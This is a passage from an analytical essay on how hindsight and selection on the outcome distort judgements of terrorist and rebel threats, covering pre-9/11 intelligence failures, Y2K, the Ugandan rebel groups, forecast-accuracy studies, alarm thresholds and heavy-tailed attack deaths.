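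Officials had also considered the danger at home. In December 1999 a customs inspector in Washington state stopped Ahmed Ressam, an Algerian who had trained in an al-Qaeda camp, as he drove off a ferry from Canada with explosives in his car. He later confessed that he had meant to bomb Los Angeles airport. Jordanian police broke up another plot at about the same time. The White House's security staff then reviewed the government's handling of the millennium alert. Attorney General John Ashcroft told the 9/11 Commission in 2004 that this review, finished in March 2000, had warned of a substantial al-Qaeda network inside the United States and had recommended tougher visa and border controls. Ashcroft had a motive to stress this, because the warning had gone to the previous administration. The Commission found that President Bill Clinton and his advisers paid attention to border security but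 made no significant improvements before they left office.

The reviewers were only partly right, although hindsight makes them look prophetic. They believed that a hidden network was already established in the country, a belief that later helped produce the inflated counts of 2002. The Commission concluded that the threat "was not from sleeper cells" of this kind. Al-Qaeda had sent new men from abroad. The reviewers' remedy fitted the plot better than their diagnosis did, because the hijackers had to get visas and cross the border.

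### Which failures survive the correction

To correct for hindsight, one can ask whether an official's decision would have been a mistake even if no attack had followed.

By that test, the clearest failure concerns two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. In January 2000 the CIA tracked Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Malaysia and knew he had an American visa. In March it learned that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody put either man on the State Department's watchlist until 24 August 2001. By then they had rented rooms in San Diego from an FBI informant. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had missed at least five chances to learn about them, some because the CIA had not passed on what it knew. When the FBI finally began to look for Mihdhar, an analyst marked the request "Routine", which gave the New York office 30 days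 to respond, and the office assigned one inexperienced agent.

Officials could have seen that a suspected terrorist with a visa belonged on a watchlist without imagining hijacked airliners. But the Commission thought watchlisting the two men probably would not have prevented the attacks, because neither was a pilot and al-Qaeda had coped when other operatives failed to enter the country.

The agencies' 1997 estimate of terrorism also fails the test, because it underestimated the threat on the evidence they already had. They had learned in 1996 and 1997 that bin Laden led his own terrorist group and had been involved in attacks on Americans. Yet the estimate mentioned him in only three sentences and did not mention al-Qaeda, and the agencies wrote no other national estimate of terrorism before September 2001.

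The handling of Zacarias Moussaoui's case was partly defensible. Agents in Minnesota arrested him in August 2001 after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school. They wanted to search his laptop, but FBI headquarters, on an arguable reading of the law, thought there was too little evidence of a link to a foreign terrorist group to get a warrant. The FBI's internal communication is much harder to defend. The CIA's director received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly" in late August, but the FBI's own acting director did not hear of the arrest until 11 September.

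The Phoenix agent's memo about flight schools looks better in hindsight than it was. Headquarters should have read it sooner, but the agent was offering a theory based on a few students, and the four hijackers who flew the planes already had their pilot's licences when he wrote it.

The charge that officials should have foreseen the method is weaker still. In 1999 the Federal Aviation Administration's analysts considered a suicide hijacking, but judged it a last resort because hijackers would want to bargain for prisoners. Military planners dropped an exercise in which an airliner crashed into the Pentagon, partly because it seemed unrealistic. Even Clarke, when he urged his superiors on 4 September 2001 to imagine the day after an attack, wrote of hundreds of dead rather than thousands.

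The Commission's narrower complaint is that the government had developed careful methods for anticipating a surprise attack, but these "were not really tried" against al-Qaeda. This criticism would be fair even if no attack had followed. The Commission adds that analysts who had used these methods to study aircraft as weapons would soon have thought of watching flight schools. Perhaps they would have, but analysts studying every plausible method of attack would also have listed things to watch for at ports, tunnels, reservoirs and stadiums.

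In the summer of 2001 the intelligence agencies did not underestimate the chance of a large attack somewhere. Officials expected it abroad, which was reasonable given the reports they had, but the government failed to prepare for one at home. On 5 July Clarke and the CIA briefed the domestic agencies, whose representatives came away believing they were not allowed to send warnings to their field offices. Nobody gave them a plan, although 16 months earlier the White House's own review had warned of a network in the country.

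The Commission also drew a more general lesson, that the government "tended to underestimate a threat that grew ever greater". It based this lesson on one threat that did grow, so the lesson may partly reflect selection on the outcome.

### Warnings that look false because they worked

Hindsight can also make people who gave good warnings look wrong. In late June 2001 American officials feared an attack within days, perhaps on the Fourth of July. They closed the embassy in Yemen and moved warships out of port in Bahrain, and the CIA pressed foreign governments to break up suspected cells. Operations in 20 countries followed. The holiday passed without an attack. The 9/11 Commission thinks the arrests may have prevented attacks on two or three embassies, but anyone judging only by the outcome would call the warnings a false alarm.

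Betts cites the historian Avi Shlaim's point that when analysts correctly predict an attack, their forecast will look wrong if the enemy cancels because it has lost the advantage of surprise. This may have happened to Israel in 1973. In May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, warned that Egypt might attack, and no attack came. He lost credibility with his colleagues and could not persuade them in October, when he was right. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, later described the May scare as a deliberate deception, but some historians think he had planned a real attack and postponed it.

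A past danger comes to seem smaller over time, even when everyone accepts that it was real. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* reports a field study and two experiments on attacks that almost succeeded. As time passed, people thought similar attacks were less likely and that the failed attack had come less close to succeeding.

### The Year 2000 problem

The Year 2000 computer problem is a well-known case of a disputed warning. Many older programs stored a year as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Some experts predicted failures in banking, electricity and transport. Americans spent about $100 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January. Programmers said the repairs had worked, while sceptics said there had never been much danger.

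The quiet New Year in the United States could not settle whether the Y2K bug had been a serious danger. Suppose someone thought there was a 50 percent chance that the bug would cause widespread chaos without repairs, and a 90 percent chance that repairs would prevent it. A quiet New Year should lower their belief in the danger only to about 47 percent, because it was likely either way. Now suppose another country made few repairs and had only a 20 percent chance of avoiding chaos if the danger was real. A quiet New Year there should lower the same person's belief from 50 percent to about 17 percent.

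Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent much less than the United States, but they also had few serious problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin has cited this, and the many small businesses that did nothing, as evidence that much of the spending was unnecessary.

Countries that did little are an imperfect comparison. Some of them relied less on computers, and they also benefited from other people's repairs, because companies such as Microsoft and IBM sold corrected software all over the world. The best comparison would be between similar organisations running the same programs, where only some had repaired them.

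Two other kinds of evidence show that the Y2K bug was real and that fixing important systems was worthwhile. The first comes from tests in which engineers set the clock forward on unrepaired systems. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in Michigan, the security system shut down and would not let anyone in or out. The second comes from faults that got past the repairs. In 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

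We can judge the predictions that the year 2000 bug would cause general collapse without knowing what happened on 1 January. Many accounting programs had to handle the year 2000 during 1999, when governments began their 2000 fiscal years. New York State began its fiscal year in April and most other American states began theirs in July, with few failures. Accounting programs don't run power stations, but anyone still predicting general collapse that autumn was ignoring a fairly good test.

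These methods are harder to apply to armed groups. Investigators can't test what would have happened if a plot had gone ahead, and a country that ignores a group may stay safe only because the group prefers another target. They have to rely on evidence such as weapons, confessions and the group's own records. Ressam's explosives showed that the customs inspector had stopped a real attack. Nobody has published evidence nearly as good that the arrests of summer 2001 saved embassies from attack.

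## What complete records of armed groups and forecasts show

Even a historian with no hindsight bias can misjudge governments by studying only the armed groups that became famous. Al-Qaeda and the Taliban both began small, and officials were slow to see what they would become. Hardly anyone writes about the small groups that officials ignored and that then fell apart, so the famous cases can't show whether officials usually underestimate small groups. Social scientists use the term "selection on the outcome" for the mistake of drawing a general conclusion from cases chosen because of how they ended. Avoiding it requires a list of all the groups that formed, whatever became of them.

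### Sixteen rebellions in Uganda

Yoweri Museveni seized power in Uganda in January 1986, and over the next two decades 16 rebel groups formed to overthrow him. In *How Insurgency Begins*, the political scientist Janet Lewis tried to find them all, including those that collapsed almost at once. The fieldwork took about 14 months (Larson and Lewis 2014, *Ethnic Grievances or Ethnic Networks?*). Lewis used documents from Uganda's Amnesty Commission and interviewed former rebels, intelligence officers and villagers. She counted groups that had a command structure and had carried out or planned an act of violence against the state.

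Only four of the 16 armed groups became viable threats to the Ugandan government: the Lord's Resistance Army, the Holy Spirit Movement, the Uganda People's Army and the Allied Democratic Forces. The other 12 never held a base in Uganda for more than a month or two.

Most researchers would never have come across many of these failures. Of the 16 groups, the widely used Correlates of War dataset includes only the Lord's Resistance Army, and a more detailed dataset from Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, known as UCDP/PRIO, includes seven. UCDP/PRIO includes a conflict only once news media have reported at least 25 battle deaths in a calendar year, so a group that the army breaks up early may never appear. Lewis checked 189 statistical articles on civil conflict in leading journals and found that 147 relied on these two datasets or on two similar ones. The gaps extend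 beyond Uganda. Gjerløw, reviewing the book, reports that Lewis also identified 83 armed groups in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015, and that UCDP/PRIO includes only 32 percent of them.

If Ugandan officials had predicted that every new armed group would fail, their record would look better or worse depending on which groups a researcher studied.

| Groups studied | Number of groups | Became viable | How often the officials were wrong |
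|---|---|---|---|
| Those in Correlates of War | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Those that became viable | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Those in UCDP/PRIO | 7 | At most 4 | At most 57% |
| All that formed | 16 | 4 | 25% |

So someone who studied only the four viable groups would find that the officials were wrong every time, even though they were right about 12 of the 16 groups overall.

The rebels made a similar mistake about their own chances. Most of the former rebel leaders Lewis interviewed mentioned that Museveni had begun his successful rebellion with just 26 men, and they thought they could do the same. They were reasoning from the one rebellion that had won, and all of their own failed.

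Officials would have struggled to pick out the four in advance. In its first days the Lord's Resistance Army was a small band with few weapons that tried to win villagers over, often by singing to them, and it looked much like the other 15. Lewis argues that a new group's survival depends mainly on whether the people around it keep its secrets, because even a weak army can destroy a few dozen men once it knows where they are.

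Larson and Lewis compare two rebel groups that started in eastern Uganda in 1987. The Uganda People's Army formed in an area where nearly everyone belonged to one ethnic group and families had relatives in many villages. News of the rebels spread quickly, people expected them to win, and hardly anyone informed on them. The rebels kept two bases for about six months without much trouble from the government. The other group, Fight Obote Back Again, formed in an area with several ethnic groups that seldom intermarried. People there knew less about the rebels, doubted they would last, and often reported them.

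The same pattern holds across all 16 armed groups. In areas where a group became viable, two people picked at random had on average a 20 percent chance of belonging to different ethnic groups, compared with 47 percent in areas where the group failed. This is a useful clue, but 16 groups are too few to make it a reliable rule.

### What the Ugandan failures do not prove

Some of the 12 groups that failed, out of 16, did so only because the government took them seriously, so the failures do not show that ignoring the rebels would have been wise. Fight Obote Back Again, for example, kept trying to set up a base in Uganda, and each time the army found out and drove it off. Suppose that six of the 12 failures happened only because soldiers acted on such information. A government that did nothing would then have faced ten viable groups instead of four, and its prediction that every group would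 fail would have been wrong in ten of 16 cases.

Viability is also a low bar. Larson and Lewis count a group as viable if it kept a base in the country with at least 100 troops for at least three months. The Uganda People's Army had well over 1,000 men at its height, but it never came within hundreds of kilometres of the capital, and it made peace in 1992. All 16 groups wanted to take over the government and none succeeded, so officials who predicted only that they would stay in power would have been right every time. But they would have been badly wrong to predict that no group would do terrible harm. The Lord's Resistance Army's war with the government drove an estimated 1.8 million people from their homes, and the group abducted roughly 25,000 children.

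Malone (2018), in *Insurgency Formation and Civil War Onset*, found a similar share of failures around the world. Of 963 armed groups that began violent campaigns between 1970 and 2012, only a quarter became full insurgencies. The match with Uganda is partly a coincidence, because Lewis also counted groups that had only planned an attack. Malone argues that governments put their effort in the wrong places because they cannot tell how capable a group is. If that is right, they will overreact to some groups and underreact to others, without leaning consistently either way.

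### How long terrorist groups last

In a 1992 encyclopedia article, the political scientist David Rapoport wrote that perhaps as many as 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year, which would make them even more fragile than Uganda's rebels. The figure was an educated guess, since nobody had yet compiled a worldwide dataset of terrorist groups. Dozens of later works repeated it, and one changed it to "well over 90 percent". Rapoport narrowed the claim to left-wing groups in 2004, but few of the people who quoted him noticed.

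In *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, Phillips (2017) checked the 90 percent claim against the eight largest worldwide datasets. None of them supports it, even for left-wing groups.

| Number of groups in the dataset | Share that lasted a year or less |
|---|---|
| 586 | 26% |
| 633 | 28% |
| 648 | 25% |
| 897 (a random sample of 100) | 59% |
| 1,414 | 67% |
| 2,103 | 74% |
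| 2,223 | 68% |
| 2,437 | 71% |

Across the eight datasets, an average of 52 percent of terrorist groups fail within a year, and Phillips concludes that about half do. That is a fair correction to the 90 percent figure but a poor estimate of the true one, because only one dataset comes within ten points of the average. The share is about a quarter in the three smallest datasets and about two thirds in the larger ones. Phillips thinks the small datasets probably omit many short-lived groups, which would make terrorist groups look more durable than they are. The large datasets may make them look less durable, because if an established group claims one attack under a new name, a researcher may record a separate group that died within a year.

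The two datasets differ more over longer periods. In the dataset of 2,103 groups, 74 percent ended within a year, and 78 percent of the rest ended before their tenth year, so about 6 in every 100 groups reached it. The same calculation for the dataset of 586 gives about 48 in every 100. Both figures are rough, partly because the newest groups formed less than ten years before the data ended. Still, an official who wants the base rate of long-lasting groups can get very different answers from two respectable sources.

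Even with a perfect count of short-lived groups, officials would not know how many were harmless. A group can kill many people in its first year. Its members can also carry on under another name, as Jones and Libicki found.

### Collections of false alarms

Writers on threat inflation also select their cases by outcome, but they choose alarms that came to nothing. In his lecture *The Dangers of Alarmism*, John Mueller (2015) says that every foreign policy threat of recent decades that people came to accept as significant seems to have been exaggerated. His main examples are the Soviet Union, communists in the United States and terrorists after September 11. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Harry Truman feared that failing to respond would lead to a third world war, and the American defence budget then quadrupled. Yet historians have found no serious plans in the Soviet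 archives for an unprovoked attack on western Europe. In 1972 alone, the FBI opened 65,000 new files in its search for communists.

Some of these were probably real cases of threat inflation. But John Mueller starts from threats that people had accepted as significant, which excludes any danger that people wrongly dismissed. The Taliban before September 11 may be an example, since he lists them among the enemies that Americans did not find alarming. He also accepts that Japan and Hitler's Germany were more dangerous than people thought before the Second World War. His evidence supports the claim that governments often exaggerate the threats they fear, but it cannot show that they exaggerate threats more often than they underestimate them.

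The same agency can look complacent or alarmist depending on which cases a historian studies. Imagine again a well-calibrated security service that watches 1,000 groups and warns about 100, including 15 of the 20 that go on to attack. A historian of surprise attacks would study the 20 attackers and find that the service missed a quarter of them, while a historian of false alarms would study the 100 warnings and find that 85 were not followed by an attack. Neither would have reason to write about the 895 groups that never attacked and that the service did not warn about.

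### Forecasts scored whatever happened

Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring every forecast in a large set, whether or not anything dramatic happened. Few governments make this possible. Mandel and Irwin write in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021) that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, and so do not know how those forecasts tend to go wrong.

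A Canadian intelligence unit was an exception. From March 2005 to December 2011, its 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa gave most of their forecasts a probability, from 0 to 10 out of 10, in the internal versions of their reports. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) found 1,943 of these forecasts and had two outside experts determine what had happened in each case. After they removed the forecasts with unclear outcomes and a few others, 1,514 remained.

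The analysts did very well, landing on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Mandel and Barnes also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The analysts scored 0.074, which rose only to 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes put back the unclear cases with partial scores.

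The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. When they called an event 75 percent likely, readers would have done better to treat it as about 90 percent likely. They were most cautious about the questions that were hardest and mattered most to policymakers.

The analysts also did not lean towards predicting that things would happen. The average probability they gave was within one percentage point of the share of predicted outcomes that occurred. This is good evidence against a general bias, but it does not show that they judged threats correctly on average, because many of the predicted outcomes were reassuring. One forecast stated that distrust between a country and an armed group was almost certain to keep them from forming a stronger alliance. If the two had formed one anyway, Mandel and Barnes would have counted the forecast as a false positive, although the analysts had underestimated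 a danger.

In their commentary *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) warned against reading too much into the results. Tetlock's earlier research had found that experts were poor at political forecasting, but he had often asked them to forecast five years ahead or more. 96 percent of the Canadian forecasts were for less than a year ahead. Over half were almost perfect, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. Mandel and Barnes answered part of this criticism in a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*. They scored another 2,013 forecasts, found the same mixture of accuracy and underconfidence, and found no support for the claim that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

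A more serious objection is that a Brier score treats a missed catastrophe like any other error. Tetlock and Mellers write that nobody will applaud analysts who were wrong only once but missed a world war. Suppose one of the 1,514 forecasts had been about such a war, and the analyst gave it a 2 percent chance when the evidence supported 20 percent. If the war then broke out, this mistake would have worsened the average score by only about 0.0002. A unit can therefore have an excellent average score and still underestimate the few threats that matter most.

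### What officials get wrong in surveys

Jeffrey Friedman found much worse judgement when he surveyed 1,894 security officials between 2015 and 2023 for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. The officials, at four defence colleges in North America and Europe, each estimated how likely 30 to 40 statements were to be true. Most statements concerned facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The officials were overconfident about these, and even more overconfident about the smaller number of statements that were forecasts.

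Their average Brier score was 0.280. About two thirds would have scored better by answering 50 percent to every question. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge.

| | Canadian analysts | Officials in the survey |
|---|---|---|
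| What they judged | Forecasts they had written for intelligence reports | Statements written for a survey |
| Who checked the judgement | Managers and often colleagues | Nobody |
| Average Brier score | 0.074 | 0.280 |
| Typical error | Too little confidence | Too much confidence |

The two groups had different tasks, so the scores do not show that Canadian analysts are better than other officials. Analysts can leave anything that is too hard to judge out of a report, while the officials had to answer whatever Jeffrey Friedman asked. But the comparison suggests that time, expertise and having to defend a judgement make a large difference. Officials who form a view of an armed group in a hurried meeting may score closer to the officials in the survey than to the Canadian analysts.

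The officials' tendency to lean towards whichever statement they read appeared in 244 of the 280 pairs of opposite statements that Jeffrey Friedman tested. It added about five percentage points to the average answer.

This habit inflates threats only when the question is about a threat. Officials considering whether a group is planning an attack will tend to put the chance too high, but if they consider whether the same group is finished, they will tend to be too reassured. One of Jeffrey Friedman's questions was whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022, and people who overestimated that chance were too hopeful. Security agencies probably ask more often about dangers than about their absence, which would produce some inflation overall, but nobody has counted their questions. Friedman recommends considering several possibilities at once. American analysts should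 have asked what Iraq's aluminium tubes were for, with rockets as one possible answer, instead of asking only whether they were for a nuclear programme.

Before they began, Jeffrey Friedman had some of the officials read about how overconfident earlier participants had been. The reading took about two minutes and improved their average score to 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not read it. They would still have done better by answering 50 percent every time.

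### Underestimation, inflation or a swing

Showing that governments steadily underestimate armed groups requires evidence that their estimates are too low on average, counting the groups that failed as well as the ones that grew. Nobody has the data to test this directly. Lewis recorded what became of the Ugandan groups, but not how dangerous officials thought each one was when it formed, and neither forecasting study gives separate results for armed groups. The complete records do undercut the best-known argument for the claim, which relies on famous groups that officials once dismissed. Most new groups fail, so a list of those famous cases is weak evidence of how often officials are wrong to dismiss a group. Some underestimates are well documented, such as the American agencies' 1997 estimate of terrorism, which did not mention al-Qaeda. But al-Qaeda was a new kind of enemy, and agencies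 tend to respond slowly to those.

The claim that governments steadily inflate threats has slightly more support, because the officials in the survey leaned towards believing what they were asked about. But an error of five percentage points is too small to explain why officials believed there were thousands of al-Qaeda sleeper agents, and the Canadian analysts did not lean that way.

Miscalibration also makes some threats look too large and others too small. The table shows how often statements in Jeffrey Friedman's survey proved true, alongside the correction that Mandel and Barnes found would improve the Canadian forecasts.

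| Probability given | How often such statements were true in the survey | Suggested correction for the Canadian forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 0% |
| 90% | 57% | 100% |

If these results apply to attacks, an overconfident official who gives an attack a 10 percent chance is too calm, and one who gives it a 90 percent chance is too alarmed. An underconfident analyst makes the opposite errors, and so exaggerates the risk mainly when an attack is unlikely. Most attacks that analysts consider are unlikely, so even careful analysts may slightly exaggerate many small threats.

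Steady inflation is more plausible in what leaders and agencies tell the public than in their private forecasts. The Canadian analysts wrote their numbers for internal use, and the officials answered a confidential survey, so neither group had reason to frighten an audience or defend a budget. Before the Iraq war, much of the inflation came from politicians who repeated an intelligence estimate without its doubts, which scoring the estimate would not have detected.

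Tetlock and Mellers suggest that agencies alternate between missing threats and raising false alarms. When politicians blame an agency for one of these errors, its easiest response is to warn more readily after a missed attack or less readily after a false alarm. Neither change makes the agency better at telling real dangers from false ones. John Mueller quotes Jervis's remark that "those who remember the past are condemned to making the opposite mistakes", and suspects that people exaggerated the Soviet threat partly because they had underestimated Hitler.

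Such swings have happened several times. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear bomb than American agencies had thought, and in 2002 the agencies wrongly concluded that it had restarted its nuclear programme. Officials who had paid too little attention to al-Qaeda before September 11 were soon estimating that it had thousands of sleeper agents. A swing in the other direction may have followed the Iraq war. In January 2014 President Barack Obama, who had opposed that war, compared jihadists who had just taken the Iraqi city of Fallujah to a junior sports team. The next month the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency warned Congress that the Islamic State would probably try to take more territory that year, and in June it captured Mosul.

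A higher estimate after an attack doesn't prove overreaction, because a sensible agency would also raise its estimate. Suppose an agency thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the world is fairly safe, with a 2 percent chance of a major attack each year, and a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous, with a 20 percent chance of one each year. Its overall estimate for the coming year is 5.6 percent. If an attack happens, the dangerous world becomes much more likely, and by Bayes' rule the estimate for the following year should rise to about 15 percent. The agency would nearly triple its estimate without overreacting. After September 11, many people went much further. Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, later recalled that any security expert would have predicted dozens of similar attacks over several years.

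Selection on the outcome also affects the evidence for swings. Anyone who starts from a famous shock has chosen an event that surprised people, so earlier estimates of the threat will nearly always look too low. Shocks that did not lead to exaggeration are easier to forget. For example, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Americans did not conclude that the country was full of bombers like Timothy McVeigh.

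The American record on terrorism still looks more like a swing between underestimating and overestimating the threat than a constant bias in either direction. But the return from overestimating is slow. FBI analysts took more than three years after September 11 to report that they had found no true sleepers. Public alarm can last much longer. John Mueller notes that the share of Americans who thought communists at home were a great danger did not fall in the ten years after 1954, and had fallen by only a quarter after twenty.

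Researchers could test for a swing more fairly by comparing scored forecasts from before and after a shock. The Canadian forecasts might allow this, because they covered the Middle East until the end of 2011, the year in which uprisings that few experts had predicted overthrew the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt and Libya. Mandel and Barnes did not make that comparison. If the analysts had put the chance of unrest too low in 2010 and too high in late 2011, that would be better evidence of a swing than any list of famous failures.

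## How to decide how much alarm a threat warrants

Scoring forecasts can show whether an agency's probabilities are accurate, but not what anyone should do about them. If good analysts say that an armed group has a 5 percent chance of mounting a major attack, ministers still have to decide whether that is high enough to justify a response, which depends on the response they are considering.

### The alarm threshold

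Suppose an attack has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A response costs *C* and prevents a share *e* of the loss. Without the response the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the government pays *C* and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. The response is worth taking if it lowers the total, which happens when *peL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*eL*).

The right-hand side is the alarm threshold, the probability above which a response is worthwhile. If *C* is 1, *e* is 0.5 and *L* is 100, the threshold is 1/50, or 2 percent.

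Weather forecasters have long used a version of this rule. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. It is worth taking once the chance of bad weather exceeds 10 percent. Nesse (2018) uses the rule in *The smoke detector principle* to explain why animals panic so easily. If running away burns 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, an animal should run from any noise that has more than a 1 percent chance of being a lion.

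Each response to a threat has its own threshold. The table shows four responses to an invented group whose attack would cause £1 billion of harm.

| Response | Cost | Share of the loss it prevents | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a few officers look into the group | £100,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Guard the likely targets | £20 million | 40% | 5% |
| Raid the group's bases | £200 million | 50% | 40% |
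| Invade the country that shelters it | £5 billion | 80% | 625% |

A threshold above 100 percent means that the response isn't worthwhile even if the attack is certain. If the probability of an attack is 10 percent, the government should investigate the group and guard the targets, but not raid the bases.

Each of these thresholds applies to a response used on its own. If the guards are already in place, only £600 million of the loss remains, and the threshold for a raid that would halve that loss rises from 40 to 67 percent. A government that already has good defences should therefore need stronger evidence of a threat before adding another.

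The formula also uses the same cost for a response whether or not the danger is real. Against armed groups, a response may cost more when the alarm is false, because soldiers who raid a harmless village can turn its people into enemies. If a response costs *C*₁ when the danger is real and *C*₀ when it isn't, the threshold becomes *C*₀ / (*C*₀ + *eL* − *C*₁). In the first example, raising *C*₀ from 1 to 5 moves the threshold from 2 percent to about 9 percent.

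### The one percent doctrine

In a 2006 book, the journalist Ron Suskind described how Vice President Dick Cheney reacted in November 2001 to reports that a Pakistani scientist had offered nuclear expertise to al-Qaeda. If there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response." Suskind called this the one percent doctrine.

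Acting on a 1 percent chance of an attack is sound if the response costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent. John Mueller and Mark Stewart put the loss from a nuclear bomb in New York at $5 trillion. At a 1 percent chance, a response that would halve the risk is worth up to $25 billion. Pakistan detained and questioned Bashiruddin Mahmood, a retired nuclear engineer who had met Osama bin Laden in August 2001, and the CIA's director flew to Islamabad to press for more action. These steps cost far less than $25 billion and would have been worth taking even if the chance had been 1 in 10,000.

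But treating the 1 percent as a certainty would justify spending up to $2.5 trillion on the same response, a hundred times too much. A war that cost $1 trillion and halved the risk would be justified only if the probability were at least 40 percent. A government that faced a hundred separate 1 percent dangers would expect about one of them to be real, but it would pay as if all of them were. It also couldn't decide which dangers to deal with first, since it would treat a 1 percent danger and a 90 percent danger alike.

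The doctrine also contradicts itself. An attack on Pakistan would surely have carried at least a 1 percent chance that somebody would steal or use one of its nuclear weapons. Officials would have to treat that catastrophe as certain too, so the doctrine would require them both to attack and not to attack.

Cheney added that the question was "not about our analysis" but about the response. He was right that governments often have to act without proof, but they still need analysis to decide how much to do.

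### Why a good warning system gives mostly false alarms

When a danger is rare, most alarms are false, so officials need to know when an alarm is worth acting on. Suppose 100 armed groups form and 5 will become serious threats. A warning system that catches 80 percent of the serious groups and wrongly flags 20 percent of the others will flag 4 of the 5 serious groups and 19 of the other 95. Only 4 of its 23 alarms, or about 17 percent, will be correct. If only 1 group in 1,000 became serious, about 1 alarm in 250 would be correct.

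The system is still useful. An alarm raises the chance that a group is serious from 5 to 17 percent, and the absence of one lowers it to about 1.3 percent (1 group in 77). Whether officials should act on the alarm depends on the response:

- If the threshold is 10 percent, they should act against the 23 flagged groups and leave the rest alone.
- If it is 1 percent, they should act against all 100, and the alarms make no difference.
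- If it is 40 percent, they should not act on an alarm without more evidence.

*Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, an analysis of software that detects hackers, also concludes that the best decision may be to ignore an alarm, or to respond when there hasn't been one.

A low base rate doesn't justify an unlimited number of false alarms, though. An animal that runs from any noise with at least a 1 percent chance of being a lion will also run from noises that are 20 or 90 percent likely to be one. Nesse writes that 99 percent of responses at this threshold will be false alarms, but that is true only of noises with exactly a 1 percent chance. A well-judged set of alarms should therefore be right more often than the threshold alone suggests.

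How many false alarms to accept also depends on whether the aim is to reduce the average loss or to avoid the worst losses. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) considers a hazard, such as a freeze, that strikes on one day in 30 and where protection costs a tenth of the loss. The table applies his figures to 3,000 days, of which 100 are freezing.

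| | Never warn | Warn so as to minimise the average cost | Warn so as to limit the loss in a very bad month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing days with a warning | 0 | 47 | 75 |
| False alarms | 0 | 232 | 667 |
| Total cost, where one unprotected freezing day costs 1 | 100 | 81 | 99 |

The most cautious policy costs almost as much as never warning at all, though it makes months with several unprotected freezes much rarer. Someone who could not survive such a month might reasonably choose this policy. But Stephenson also finds that as a hazard becomes extremely rare, forecasters tend to catch a smaller share of its occurrences. Acting on their warnings then lowers the average cost only if they warn much less often than the hazard occurs.

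Many false alarms about volcanoes may be worth accepting. In 2014 Mount Ontake in Japan erupted with little warning and killed 63 people. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, ran a forecasting model on old seismic data and estimated that acting on its forecasts would have cut the losses by about 90 percent, despite 40 false alarms. Each false alarm would have cost little, since officials only had to close some trails. The estimate rests on a single eruption, and the researchers already knew when it had happened. At Ruapehu in New Zealand, no serious eruption came during the years they studied, and by the end the precautions had cost more than doing nothing.

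### Heavy-tailed harm

The loss *L* is hard to estimate for armed groups because a few attacks cause so much of the damage. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analysed 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968. They killed an average of 4.35 people each, but the September 11 attack on New York killed 2,749, about 7 percent of all the deaths in the dataset.

Harm like this is heavy-tailed. The deaths in these attacks roughly follow a power law, in which the frequency of attacks that kill *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−α), with α about 2.4. Attacks that kill at least 10 people are therefore about 25 times as common as attacks that kill at least 100, which are in turn about 25 times as common as attacks that kill at least 1,000. If Americans' heights also followed a power law, with the same average as now, about 10,000 Americans would be as tall as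 a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

Many other kinds of harm have heavy tails. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) reports that the worst 5 percent of European losses from floods, storms and extreme temperatures made up 64 percent of the total, while the smallest 75 percent made up 7 percent. According to *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026), deaths in armed conflicts routinely follow the same kind of pattern.

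Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how surprising the September 11 attack was. They removed it from a list of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 and fitted curves to the rest, the largest of which had killed about 500 people. Under one curve, each attack had about a 1 in 37,000 chance of killing at least 2,749. The chance that at least one of the 13,274 would do so was therefore

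1 − (1 − 1/37,000)^13,274, or about 30 percent.

Other curves fitted the data about equally well, and the estimates ranged from 11 to 35 percent. An attack of that size was therefore unlikely, but not a freak event.

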